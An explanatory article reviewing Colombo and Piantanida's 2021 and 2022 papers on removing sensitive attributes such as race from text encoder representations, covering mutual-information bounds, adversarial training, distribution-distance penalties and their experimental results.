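# Removing sensitive attributes from text representations: the work of Pierre Colombo and Pablo Piantanida

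## Why remove a sensitive attribute from a text representation, and how is removal measured?

Most modern text classifiers work in two stages. A neural network called the encoder turns a text into a vector of numbers, the representation Z. A second and usually much smaller network, the classifier, uses Z to predict a task label Y, such as whether the text is positive or negative. Removing a sensitive attribute means training the encoder so that Z carries no information about some property S of the author, such as race, gender or age, but stays useful for predicting Y.

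Pierre Colombo and Pablo Piantanida, with different co-authors, published two removal methods at the 2021 and 2022 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida, 2021) trains encoders to minimise an estimate of the mutual information between the representation Z and the sensitive attribute S. *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (Colombo, Staerman and colleagues, 2022) replaces that estimate with a statistical distance between the groups' representations, which needs no extra trained network.

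Colombo did his doctorate at Télécom Paris and IBM under Chloé Clavel, working closely with Piantanida. He now leads language research at the engineering school CentraleSupélec and at Equall.ai, a legal AI company. Piantanida's background is in information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information. His profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists him as a professor at Université Paris-Saclay and director of a French research laboratory in Montreal.

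### How the author's group ends up in the vector

The 2022 paper is motivated by the current use of language systems in law, insurance, education and health care. Colombo and colleagues worry about "representational harms", meaning representations that are less favourable to some social groups than to others. The practical problem is easiest to see in hiring or lending. Even if an employer deletes the race and gender fields from an application, the applicant's prose still predicts both.

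Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much of this information remains in Z. One tweet in their data reads "Naw im cool". A sentiment encoder should turn it into a vector from which the classifier can tell that the mood is positive. But the spelling "Naw" also hints at the author's dialect, and ordinary training doesn't discourage the encoder from keeping that hint. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder on sentiment alone, froze it, and then trained a new classifier to predict the author's race label from Z. It was right 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead trained the encoder to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, the accuracy of race prediction rose to 71.5%.

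Correlation between the two labels cannot explain this leak, because the researchers had balanced the data so that each race label was equally common among positive and negative tweets. A more likely explanation is that a vector that summarises a text well for one purpose tends to work for others too, which is also why pretrained encoders are useful. The leak grows when the attribute and the task label are correlated. With deliberately unbalanced data, the accuracy of predicting race from the sentiment encoder's vectors rose from 64.5% to 73.5%.

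### What the two papers set out to minimise

Colombo and his co-authors call the goal a disentangled representation, meaning that Z should keep as much of the text's content as possible and be statistically independent of S. This is narrower than another common sense of the term in machine learning, a vector whose separate parts track separate causes of variation in the data. Independence means that the vectors of both groups follow the same distribution, so seeing Z does not change the odds on S. Colombo and his co-authors define content as the relevant information in the text that does not depend on S. Relevant information that does depend on S may therefore be lost. For example, if a word signals both mood and dialect, removing information about dialect may also remove some information about mood.

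Both papers express the compromise in one training objective:

loss = CE(C(Z), Y) + λ · R(Z, S)

The first term is the task loss. C is the classifier, and CE stands for cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. R is the regulariser, a penalty that should be large when Z reveals S and small when it does not. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 the encoder trains only for the task. As λ grows, training sacrifices more task accuracy for the same reduction in the penalty, and at some point Z may no longer be usable for the task. Since nobody knows the right λ in advance, the 2022 paper trains a separate model for each of five values from 0.001 to 10.

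The two papers differ in what they use for R, and three quantities from information theory are needed to follow them. Entropy measures how uncertain S is before one looks at Z:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

With two equally large groups and logarithms to base 2, this comes to exactly one bit. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Z is known. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

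KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is never negative, it is zero only when P and Q coincide, and it generally changes if P and Q swap places. (For continuous variables such as Z, an integral replaces the sum.) Mutual information (MI) combines these ideas:

I(Z;S) = KL(P_ZS ‖ P_Z ⊗ P_S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

P_ZS is the joint distribution, which describes how often each vector occurs together with each group. P_Z ⊗ P_S is what the joint distribution would be if vector and group were independent. MI measures how far the joint distribution is from independence, which equals the number of bits by which Z reduces the uncertainty about S. If two groups are equally common and the group can be guessed from every vector with 80% confidence, 0.72 of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the MI is 0.28 bits.

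MI is useful because it limits every possible classifier at once, including ones that nobody has trained. *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks* (Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from Piantanida's group, gives a lower bound on the error of any classifier that predicts a private label from a representation. The bound depends only on the MI and the number of classes. For two balanced groups, no classifier can exceed about 64% accuracy on S at 0.06 bits, about 56% at 0.01 bits, or 50% at zero, so even 0.01 bits leaves room for a noticeable leak. The exact MI depends on the true distribution of vectors with hundreds of dimensions, which nobody knows, so it has to be estimated or bounded. The 2021 paper contributes a new bound.

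### Adversarial training

Before these papers the usual choice for R was an adversary, a classifier that learns to predict S from Z during the same training run. Each round goes like this:

1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors.
2. The main classifier predicts Y from each vector, and the adversary predicts S from the same vector.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the main classifier to reduce its error on Y, and the adversary to reduce its error on S.
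4. The algorithm adjusts the encoder to reduce the error on Y and to increase the adversary's error on S.

In the notation above, R is minus the adversary's cross-entropy. Elazar and Goldberg implemented steps 3 and 4 in a single pass with a gradient-reversal layer, which passes Z to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the correction signal by −λ on its way back to the encoder. Other implementations update the adversary several times for each update of the encoder. The method in the 2022 paper was designed to avoid the extra computation this inner loop requires.

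Feutry and colleagues had already identified a flaw in the penalty. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep lowering its loss by making the adversary more and more confidently wrong. This makes training unstable and need not remove S. With two groups, if the adversary is always wrong, reversing its answers gives S exactly. They instead penalised the gap between the adversary's loss and the loss it would have if its predictions were unrelated to the true labels, so the penalty disappears when the two losses are equal.

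They tested this on images of handwritten digits and faces, with the person's identity as the private label. On 55,767 computer-drawn faces of six characters, identity accuracy fell from 99.97% to 63.63%, while accuracy on facial expression fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. The drop in identity accuracy was large, but the result was still far above the 19.83% expected from random guessing. On 213 photographs of ten women, identity accuracy fell from 44.59% to 21.62%, but expression accuracy also fell substantially, from 39.19% to 25.68%. They took these identity scores from the network's own adversarial branch and did not train a new classifier afterwards to check them.

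Elazar and Goldberg made that check for text, and their result shaped how later work measures removal. They found that a new classifier could still predict race after the adversary no longer could. In their sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy on race dropped to around 50% and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The same thing happened in every combination they tried. In the table, leakage is the accuracy of the new classifier on S.

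| Data, task and attribute | Leakage, no adversary | Leakage, with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| DIAL, mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| PAN, mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| PAN, mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary removed more than half of the race signal from the sentiment encoder, but only about a fifth of the age and gender signals, with each signal measured from a 50% baseline.

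A new classifier may succeed where an identical one had failed because the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current version during training, whereas the new classifier has a fixed target and as much time as it needs. Elazar and Goldberg tested a different explanation, that the encoder had removed the attribute only from the tweets it trained on, and rejected it because the attribute leaked from those tweets too. They found that the tweets that revealed the attribute most consistently contained rarer words, and suggested that these words had appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them.

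Stronger adversaries helped only in part. Using five adversaries at once reduced race leakage on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the main task no longer trained. Setting λ to 5 lowered sentiment accuracy to 50%, which made the classifier useless. They advised checking every encoder with a separately trained classifier instead of trusting the adversary's own score.

### The probe test and its data

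Colombo and his co-authors follow that advice in both papers. After training, they compute Z for every text, train a new classifier (the probe) to predict S from Z, and report its accuracy as leakage alongside the accuracy on Y. A perfect encoder would combine high task accuracy with 50% leakage. If the probe beats chance on new texts, Z still contains information about S. Leakage of 50% doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a different probe might find it. Neither number measures group fairness gaps, which show whether the finished classifier makes more mistakes for one group than for another.

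The data come from Twitter. PAN, which appears only in the 2022 paper, comes from a competition to predict authors' age and gender, described in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016). It covers 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators worked out age from birth dates or degree dates on LinkedIn, and gender from names and photographs. The 2022 paper simplifies age to under 35 or not, and its task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user.

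Both papers use DIAL. The 2021 version has 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with balanced labels. The task is to predict either mention or sentiment. Mention labels come from @-mentions in the tweets, and sentiment labels come from emojis. Elazar and Goldberg, whose protocol the 2021 paper follows, deleted these markers from the text so that the classifier could not read the labels from them.

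DIAL's race label needs more care because no author in the collection stated a race. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, started from 59.2 million tweets with location data. They looked up the racial make-up of the small census area (typically 600 to 3,000 people) where each tweet was sent, and averaged the figures for each user. A statistical model then combined these averages with the words in the tweets, so a message from a mostly Black neighbourhood could still count as white-aligned because of its wording. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood, and note that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all of its speakers are African American. Elazar and Goldberg kept only the tweets to which the model gave a probability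 above 80%, and used the two dialect categories to stand for Black and white authors.

The label therefore depends partly on the same words that the encoder takes as input. This makes DIAL an unusually hard test of removal. A classifier trained directly on the race label reached 83.9%, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age on PAN. It also narrows what a good result means, because an encoder with 50% leakage on DIAL has hidden a way of writing associated with certain neighbourhoods. A Black author who writes standard English may well have the "white" label or have dropped out of the sample, and the leakage figure doesn't measure what Z reveals about that person. Hiding dialect could still be useful in itself. Blodgett and colleagues found that existing tools for identifying a text's language and parsing its grammar performed worse on tweets in African-American English than on tweets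 associated with white speakers, so people can get worse service because of how they write, whatever their race.

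## How does the 2021 paper use mutual information, and what did it achieve?

Up to a constant, the adversary's penalty is a lower bound on mutual information (MI). Minimising a lower bound does not force the MI itself down, so in 2021 Colombo and colleagues derived an upper bound for the encoder to minimise instead.

### What the adversary's loss measures

Write q(s|z) for the probability that the adversary gives to group s after seeing the vector z, and p(s|z) for the true probability. The adversary's cross-entropy, CE = −E[log q(S|Z)], splits into two parts:

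CE = H(S|Z) + KL(p‖q)

Here KL(p‖q) compares the true pairs of vector and group with the pairs one would get by drawing the group from the adversary's probabilities. It measures how wrong the adversary is. Since it is never negative, CE is at least H(S|Z), and therefore

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z) ≥ H(S) − CE

(The preprint also writes the right-hand side as H(S) − E[log q(S|Z)]. That minus sign should be a plus.)

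H(S) depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the right-hand side only by raising CE. It can do this by removing information about S, which raises H(S|Z), or by moving the adversary's predictions further from the true distribution of S given Z, which raises the KL term without removing any information. Feutry and colleagues had identified this flaw in 2018.

Suppose Z is a fair coin flip and S matches it 80% of the time. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, H(S) is 0.693 and the true MI is 0.193 (the 0.28 bits of the earlier 80% example). An adversary that assigns a probability of 70% to a match has a cross-entropy of 0.526, so the lower bound is 0.693 − 0.526 = 0.167. If the adversary assigns 50%, the bound is zero. If it assigns 1%, the bound is −2.99, even though the MI is still 0.193.

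In real training the adversary would soon correct such a mistake, which is why adversarial training removes anything. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, regard lower bounds as unsuitable for minimising MI, but their own experiments suggest that lower bounds can work, though less well than the upper bound they propose. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on a differently coloured version. During training, they minimised the MI between the part of the representation meant for content and the part meant for the image's source. Accuracy was 59.9% for a model trained on the original digits alone, between 83.3% and 88.4% with three different lower bounds, and 94.6% with their own upper bound. Two other upper bounds reached only about 76%, so using an upper bound doesn't guarantee a good result.

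### Theorem 1 and its proof

MI is H(S) minus H(S|Z), so subtracting a lower bound on H(S|Z) from an upper bound on H(S) gives an upper bound on MI. Colombo and colleagues get both bounds from a classifier that predicts S from Z, with probabilities q(s|z) as before.

For H(S), they average the classifier's predictions over all vectors. This gives q(s), the classifier's implicit estimate of how common each group is. A cross-entropy is never smaller than the corresponding entropy, so

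H(S) ≤ E[−log q(S)]

For H(S|Z), they rearrange the split of the cross-entropy, which gives H(S|Z) = CE − KL(p‖q). Subtracting one from the other yields the first half of the theorem:

I(Z;S) ≤ E[−log q(S)] − CE + KL(p‖q)

The middle term is the old adversarial penalty, and the KL term adds back what the adversary's errors subtracted from it. The right-hand side exceeds the MI only by the mismatch between q(s) and the true group sizes, so the two are equal when the classifier's average prediction matches those sizes.

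The second half replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. Let R(z,s) = p(s|z)/q(s|z) be the density ratio, which is above 1 where the classifier gives the group too little probability and below 1 where it gives too much. KL is the average of log R over the true pairs. The Rényi divergence is

D_α(p‖q) = [1/(α − 1)] · log E[R^(α−1)]

As α approaches 1, this approaches KL. The proof needs one more property, which *Rényi Divergence and Majorization (2010)* states: D_α never decreases as α grows. For any α above 1, D_α is therefore at least as large as KL, so H(S|Z) ≥ CE − D_α(p‖q), and

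I(Z;S) ≤ E[−log q(S)] − CE + D_α(p‖q)

The preprint's appendix mistakenly has ≤ instead of ≥ in the inequality for H(S|Z). The theorem itself has the right direction.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer the Rényi version, which is the looser of the two bounds. Any advantage has to show up in experiments, and Colombo and colleagues tried α = 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8.

### The critic, and why the bound becomes a surrogate

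Both versions need the ratio R, which contains the unknown true probability p(s|z). Anyone who knew p(s|z) could calculate the MI directly. In the KL version, the classifier's probabilities cancel, because log q + log R = log p. The accuracy of both versions therefore depends on how well one can estimate R.

Colombo and colleagues estimate it with a further network, the critic, which learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. A real pair consists of a text's vector and its true group. A fake pair consists of a vector and a group drawn from the classifier's probabilities. With equal numbers of both, and σ(z,s) for the critic's probability that a pair is real, the estimate is

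R(z,s) ≈ σ(z,s) / [1 − σ(z,s)]

In the coin example, matches make up 80% of the real pairs and 70% of the fake ones. An ideal critic would therefore give a matching pair a 53.3% chance of being real, so R = 0.533/0.467 = 1.14, the same as 0.8/0.7. It would give a non-matching pair a 40% chance, so R = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. As the classifier improves, the fake pairs become more like the real ones, so R approaches 1 and the correction approaches zero.

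The preprint's derivation labels real pairs u=1 and fake pairs u=0, but the equations that follow swap the two. As written, they give 1/R instead of R, which would make the KL correction negative. The correct ratio is P(u=1|z,s)/P(u=0|z,s), which matches the formula in the paper's main text.

In practice, the critic is trained on limited data while the encoder keeps changing. If it cannot distinguish the pairs at all, it returns R = 1 everywhere, the correction vanishes, and the coin's estimate falls back to 0.167, below the true MI. The theorem's inequality then no longer holds for the number the encoder minimises. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge this and call the trained quantities surrogates.

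### The rival bound, vCLUB-S

Their main competitor among MI methods came from Cheng and colleagues. CLUB stands for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, and for a representation and an attribute it reads

I(Z;S) ≤ E_real[log p(S|Z)] − E_shuffled[log p(S|Z)]

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs in which the vector and the group come from independently chosen texts. If Z reveals S, the true group is much more probable than a random one, so the difference between the averages is large. Cheng and colleagues proved that the two sides are equal only when Z and S are independent.

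This bound also needs p(s|z). The variational version, vCLUB, replaces it with q(s|z) from a trained network. vCLUB is still an upper bound if the network's joint distribution is closer to the true one than to the one in which Z and S are independent. vCLUB-S, where the last S stands for sampling, compares each text with one randomly chosen group label instead of every label in the batch, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the batch size rather than its square. *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2020) had already used this kind of bound on text, to separate a style vector from a content vector.

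vCLUB needs no critic, but it also has no term to correct for a bad classifier. The table gives all four estimates for the coin, assuming a perfect critic where one is needed. The true MI is 0.193 nats throughout, and only the classifier's probability for a match changes.

| Estimate of MI, in nats | Classifier gives 0.8 (correct) | Classifier gives 0.7 | Classifier gives 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
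| Adversarial lower bound | 0.193 | 0.167 | −2.993 |
| KL bound | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Rényi bound, α = 1.5 | 0.193 | 0.204 | 0.968 |
| vCLUB | 0.416 | 0.254 | −1.379 |

With the true conditional probabilities, CLUB gives 0.416, more than twice the MI. This looseness may matter less than it seems, because CLUB is about twice the MI when Z and S are close to independent, and halving λ would cancel that factor. The last column is more worrying, because there vCLUB rewards the encoder for confusing the classifier, as the adversarial loss does. The KL bound is unaffected by that confusion and the Rényi bound penalises it, but both advantages depend on a critic that stays accurate as the encoder changes.

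### What the training procedure involves

The fair-classification model has four networks: the encoder, the main classifier for Y, the classifier for S, and the critic. Algorithm 1 in the paper trains them in a nested loop:

1. Take a batch of texts and update the critic, using the classifier for S to produce the fake pairs.
2. Update the classifier for S on the same batch, then the main classifier.
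3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times.
4. Take a new batch and update the encoder once, to lower the task loss plus λ times the MI surrogate.

The method trains a classifier to predict S from Z, and trains the encoder against a penalty that contains the classifier's cross-entropy. The inner loop also trains a critic, which an ordinary adversary doesn't need. Colombo and colleagues write in their conclusion that the method "does not require adversarial training", but this describes the loss better than the procedure. In the 2022 paper, they count this method among those whose extra networks are slow to train and hard to tune.

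The encoder, small by later standards, was a two-layer bidirectional GRU, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. It learned its 128-dimensional word vectors from scratch. Training ran for 100,000 steps for classification and 300,000 for text generation. The classifiers for S had three layers during training, but the probe that measured leakage afterwards had two, so it was a somewhat weaker test than a three-layer probe would have been.

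### Results on DIAL

Without a penalty, the encoder leaked race about as much as in earlier studies. Colombo and colleagues then varied λ for each method and recorded leakage and accuracy on both the mention and sentiment tasks.

The KL and Rényi surrogates both reduced leakage to chance, while task accuracy fell by about 5%. On sentiment, the Rényi version removed slightly more sensitive information than the KL version. Varying λ gave intermediate degrees of removal, so a user can choose a compromise between removal and accuracy.

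vCLUB-S offered only two settings in practice. For λ below 1, leakage stayed around 60% and the task lost almost nothing. With stronger penalties leakage fell to around 50%, but few features useful for the task survived. Colombo and colleagues credit their correction term with the finer control. The results fit that explanation without establishing it, since the theory does not predict a sudden jump between two regimes.

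The adversarial loss left more information about race in Z, and it broke down above λ = 5 because the penalty overwhelmed the task loss, as one would expect from an unbounded loss. But the comparison used the standard adversary, which maximises cross-entropy, without the correction that Feutry and colleagues had proposed. The experiment therefore shows an improvement over the standard adversary, but it is unclear how much of that improvement a simpler fix would have achieved.

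The 5% loss of task accuracy may not be due to the data either. *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks (2022)* introduced another trained MI estimator, KNIFE, and tested it on mention and sentiment. KNIFE also reached chance-level leakage, with almost no loss of task accuracy.

### Changing the style of a text

The 2021 paper also applies the penalty to text generation, to rewrite a restaurant review with the opposite sentiment while keeping the rest of its content. Here S is a style label rather than a sensitive attribute. One encoder turns the review into Z, a second turns the style into a vector of eight numbers, and a decoder writes a sentence from both. If Z still contains the original sentiment, the decoder can write the sentence without using the style vector. Removing S from Z should force the decoder to use the new style.

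The main dataset has 444,101 short Yelp reviews for training, each labelled positive or negative. Colombo and colleagues evaluated the output automatically, using a classifier to check its sentiment, word overlap with the input to measure how much content was kept, and a language model's uncertainty about it to measure fluency.

More disentanglement made sentiment easier to change, but the outputs kept less of the original content. In one example from the paper, the task is to make the review "it's freshly made, very soft and flavorful" negative. At λ = 1, the Rényi model with α = 1.5 produced "it's not very good, and the service was terrible", which is negative but includes an invented complaint about service. At λ = 5, the adversarial model produced "i hate this place" and vCLUB-S "i hate it". The KL model produced "it's very fresh, flavorful and flavorful", which still describes the food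 but is also still positive.

The measurements show a similar pattern. For λ above 5, the KL version preserved content best, while the Rényi versions consistently removed more sentiment from Z. vCLUB-S again had two regimes, and even in the strong one only 40% of its outputs had the target sentiment, while other models reached 80%. The adversarial model's outputs became repetitive from λ = 5. When the attribute was the reviewer's gender, the adversarial model's leakage stayed at 55%, while the MI surrogates reduced it further.

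The adversarial loss failed most clearly with more than two classes. Colombo and colleagues used a second Yelp dataset with longer reviews and five restaurant categories, such as Asian, Mexican and bars. From λ = 0.01, the adversarial loss broke down and the generated sentences stopped being fluent, while the surrogates still allowed gradual control. Colombo and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the unbounded loss. That can only be part of the reason, because the loss is also unbounded with two classes, where it still worked with a λ at least a hundred times larger.

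Three native English speakers all rated 100 sentences from each system, rewritten to change their sentiment. Fluency and sentiment are shares of positive judgements, and content is rated from 1 to 5. The first row shows scores for rewrites by people.

| System | Sentiment | Fluency | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| Adversary | 0.63 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| vCLUB-S | 0.65 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
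| KL | 0.63 | 0.68 | 2.6 |
| Rényi, α = 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| Rényi, α = 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| Rényi, α = 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

Only the model with α = 1.5 beat both older methods on all three measures. The model with α = 1.8 was the most fluent and kept the most content, but it was the worst at changing sentiment. The annotators disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.54 for sentiment, 0.20 for fluency and 0.18 for content. With 100 sentences per system, a share near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.05 if each sentence counts once, so the sentiment scores of 0.63, 0.65 and 0.70 are too close to rank. The α = 1.8 model has a larger lead in fluency, but the annotators barely agreed on fluency.

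## How does the 2022 paper manage without a trained penalty, and does it work better?

In 2022, Colombo and colleagues criticised every penalty that contains a trained network, including their own from the year before. Such a network is trained on the vectors that the encoder currently produces. Each change to the encoder makes the network slightly out of date, so training has to update it several times before updating the encoder again. This nested loop takes time, and researchers also have to choose the extra network's architecture, its learning rate and the number of inner updates.

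They also cite two papers on the difficulty of estimating mutual information (MI). McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a lower bound on MI above about 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance of some neural estimators can grow exponentially with the true MI, and found that none of the estimators they tested on images satisfied all the basic properties of MI. Both proofs matter mostly when MI is large, but an attribute with two groups can share at most one bit (0.69 nats) with Z, so the nested loop is the better argument here.

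### Comparing the two groups directly

Write P₀ for the distribution of Z in one group and P₁ for its distribution in the other. Z is independent of S exactly when P₀ and P₁ are the same, so the encoder can minimise a distance D between them:

loss = CE(C(Z), Y) + λ · D(P₀, P₁)

MI also measures how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. With two balanced groups, it equals the average KL divergence of P₀ and P₁ from their even mixture. But KL depends on unknown probability densities, which is why the 2021 method needed extra networks. The 2022 paper chooses distances that have an explicit formula for a finite set of vectors, so training needs only one loop:

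1. Take a batch of texts and compute their vectors.
2. Compute the main classifier's error on Y.
3. Split the vectors by group and compute the distance between the two sets.
4. Update the encoder and the main classifier together.

Each estimate of the distance uses two small sets of vectors. In the paper's timing runs, a batch held 64 texts, or about 32 vectors per group, each with hundreds of coordinates. A single estimate is therefore noisy, and the method relies on the noise averaging out over thousands of updates. The formulation also assumes that S has only two values, whereas the 2021 paper tested its penalty with five classes.

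### Maximum mean discrepancy

The first distance, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares similarities within and between the groups. A function called a kernel gives each pair of vectors a similarity score. Colombo and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2h²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width h determines how quickly it falls. Then

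MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2 E[k(Z₀, Z₁)]

The first two terms are the average similarity of two vectors from the same group, and the last is the average similarity of two vectors from different groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel. (The paper prints the right-hand side as MMD, but it is the square.)

The kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* (2021) explains that a kernel made from second-degree polynomials can distinguish distributions only by their means and variances. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on fairness criteria, lists the Laplace kernel as having the same property. Colombo and colleagues also tried MMD with a Laplace kernel, but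 despite this property they report optimisation problems and poor trade-offs.

### Sinkhorn divergence

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn P₀ into P₁, where moving part of a distribution takes effort equal to the amount moved times the distance. For two sets of vectors, a transport plan is a table whose entry π_ij is the amount that moves from vector i in the first set to vector j in the second. Finding the best plan exactly takes time that grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of vectors.

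Adding an entropy term makes this cheaper:

W_ε = min over π of Σ π_ij · distance(i, j) + ε Σ π_ij log π_ij

The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table until all the totals are right. The computation it needs grows only with the square of the number of vectors. The algorithm starts afresh for each batch and doesn't train a network.

The entropy term favours plans that spread each vector's mass over many targets. As a result, moving a distribution onto itself no longer has zero cost. It also introduces a bias that would matter for removal. *From Optimal Transport to Discrepancy* (2020) points out that the distribution with the lowest W_ε to P₀ is in general not P₀ itself, so an encoder that minimised W_ε could settle on two groups that still differ. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting each group's cost to itself:

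SD = W_ε(P₀, P₁) − ½ [W_ε(P₀, P₀) + W_ε(P₁, P₁)]

Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved that the corrected quantity is never negative. It approaches the transport cost for small ε and a form of MMD for large ε. Colombo and colleagues computed both SD and MMD with a software library that accompanies that paper.

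They write that their penalties need no additional tuning, but h and ε are settings too, and the paper doesn't give the values they used.

### Three formulas for Gaussian groups

The remaining three penalties assume that each group's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated coordinates. Each group then needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ per coordinate, which are easy to estimate from a batch.

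The squared Wasserstein distance, which the paper calls W, adds up the differences in both over all coordinates:

W² = Σ [(μ₀ − μ₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)²]

The Jeffrey divergence J is the average of KL(P₀‖P₁) and KL(P₁‖P₀). The Gaussian KL formula printed in the paper is wrong. It lacks a factor of one half and has the two distributions the wrong way round. The correct version is

KL(P₀‖P₁) = ½ Σ [log(σ₁²/σ₀²) − 1 + σ₀²/σ₁² + (μ₀ − μ₁)²/σ₁²]

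The reversal makes no difference if one averages both directions, and the missing factor of 1/2 only doubles the penalty, which a smaller λ would offset. But the appendix gives the same one-directional expression as the formula for J itself, which should be symmetric, and the expression isn't. For two groups with equal means and variances of 1 and 4, it gives 1.61 or 0.64 depending on which group comes first, while the true J is 0.56.

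The Fisher-Rao distance (FR) is the length of the shortest path from one Gaussian to the other through the space of Gaussians, where a step is longer if it makes the distribution easier to tell from the previous one. For one coordinate it is

FR = √2 · log[(A + B) / (A − B)]

with A = √[(μ₀ − μ₁)²/2 + (σ₀ + σ₁)²] and B = √[(μ₀ − μ₁)²/2 + (σ₀ − σ₁)²]. For several coordinates, one takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

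The table gives the values of these formulas for three pairs of one-dimensional groups. N(0,1) is the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the MMD column uses h = 1.

| Groups | W² | J | FR | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(1,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.177 |
| The same, with every value divided by 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| N(0,1) and a variable that is −1 or +1 with equal chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

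In the last row, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so all three Gaussian formulas give zero. But checking whether a value is exactly −1 or +1 separates the groups almost perfectly. The true squared Wasserstein distance, without the Gaussian assumption, is 0.40. Ignoring correlations can also hide a difference between groups. If two coordinates are always equal in one group and always opposite in the other, each coordinate's mean and variance can match across groups even though the pair reveals the group.

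In the second row, every value is divided by ten. This removes no information, but it makes W² a hundred times smaller and MMD² about 18 times smaller, while J and FR don't change. An encoder could therefore lower W² or MMD² partly by producing smaller vectors.

Colombo and colleagues examined part of the Gaussian assumption. They measured how far each group's covariance matrix was from diagonal and found that the distance shrank as λ grew. This suggests that correlations between coordinates weakened, but the measurement doesn't test whether the distributions were Gaussian.

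### Results on DIAL

They re-implemented all the methods and compared their five penalties with an adversary and with the MI surrogate from 2021. One encoder was a two-layer recurrent network trained from scratch, much like the one in the 2021 paper. The other was BERT, a much larger network that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and they trained it further on the task. Seven penalties, five values of λ, two encoders and four combinations of task and attribute make 280 models. They report about that many, so they apparently trained each setting only once. The probe that measured leakage had three hidden layers.

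Each cell gives task accuracy, then leakage of the race label, in per cent.

| Penalty | Sentiment, recurrent | Mention, recurrent | Sentiment, BERT | Mention, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 / 68.7 | 77.5 / 66.1 | 76.2 / 76.7 | 81.7 / 79.1 |
| Adversary | 71.9 / 56.1 | 77.0 / 55.4 | 74.9 / 72.3 | 82.2 / 75.3 |
| MI | 71.6 / 56.3 | 70.0 / 55.7 | 74.5 / 70.3 | 74.9 / 55.0 |
| W | 69.3 / 50.0 | 77.6 / 50.0 | 72.3 / 54.2 | 79.0 / 53.0 |
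| MMD | 70.3 / 55.7 | 77.8 / 58.0 | 71.0 / 56.2 | 80.0 / 52.4 |
| Sinkhorn | 70.4 / 56.5 | 77.8 / 56.8 | 73.8 / 54.3 | 78.4 / 52.3 |

With the recurrent encoder, W gave the strongest results. On the mention task, it reduced leakage to 50.0% with no loss of accuracy, while the MI method lost 7.5 points and still leaked 55.7%. On sentiment, W again reached 50.0% but lost 3.9 points. MMD and Sinkhorn were no clear improvement on the adversary, which had similar leakage and similar or better accuracy. The adversary also did slightly better than the MI method in both leakage and accuracy on both tasks, contrary to the paper's statement that MI gives better-disentangled representations with less loss of accuracy.

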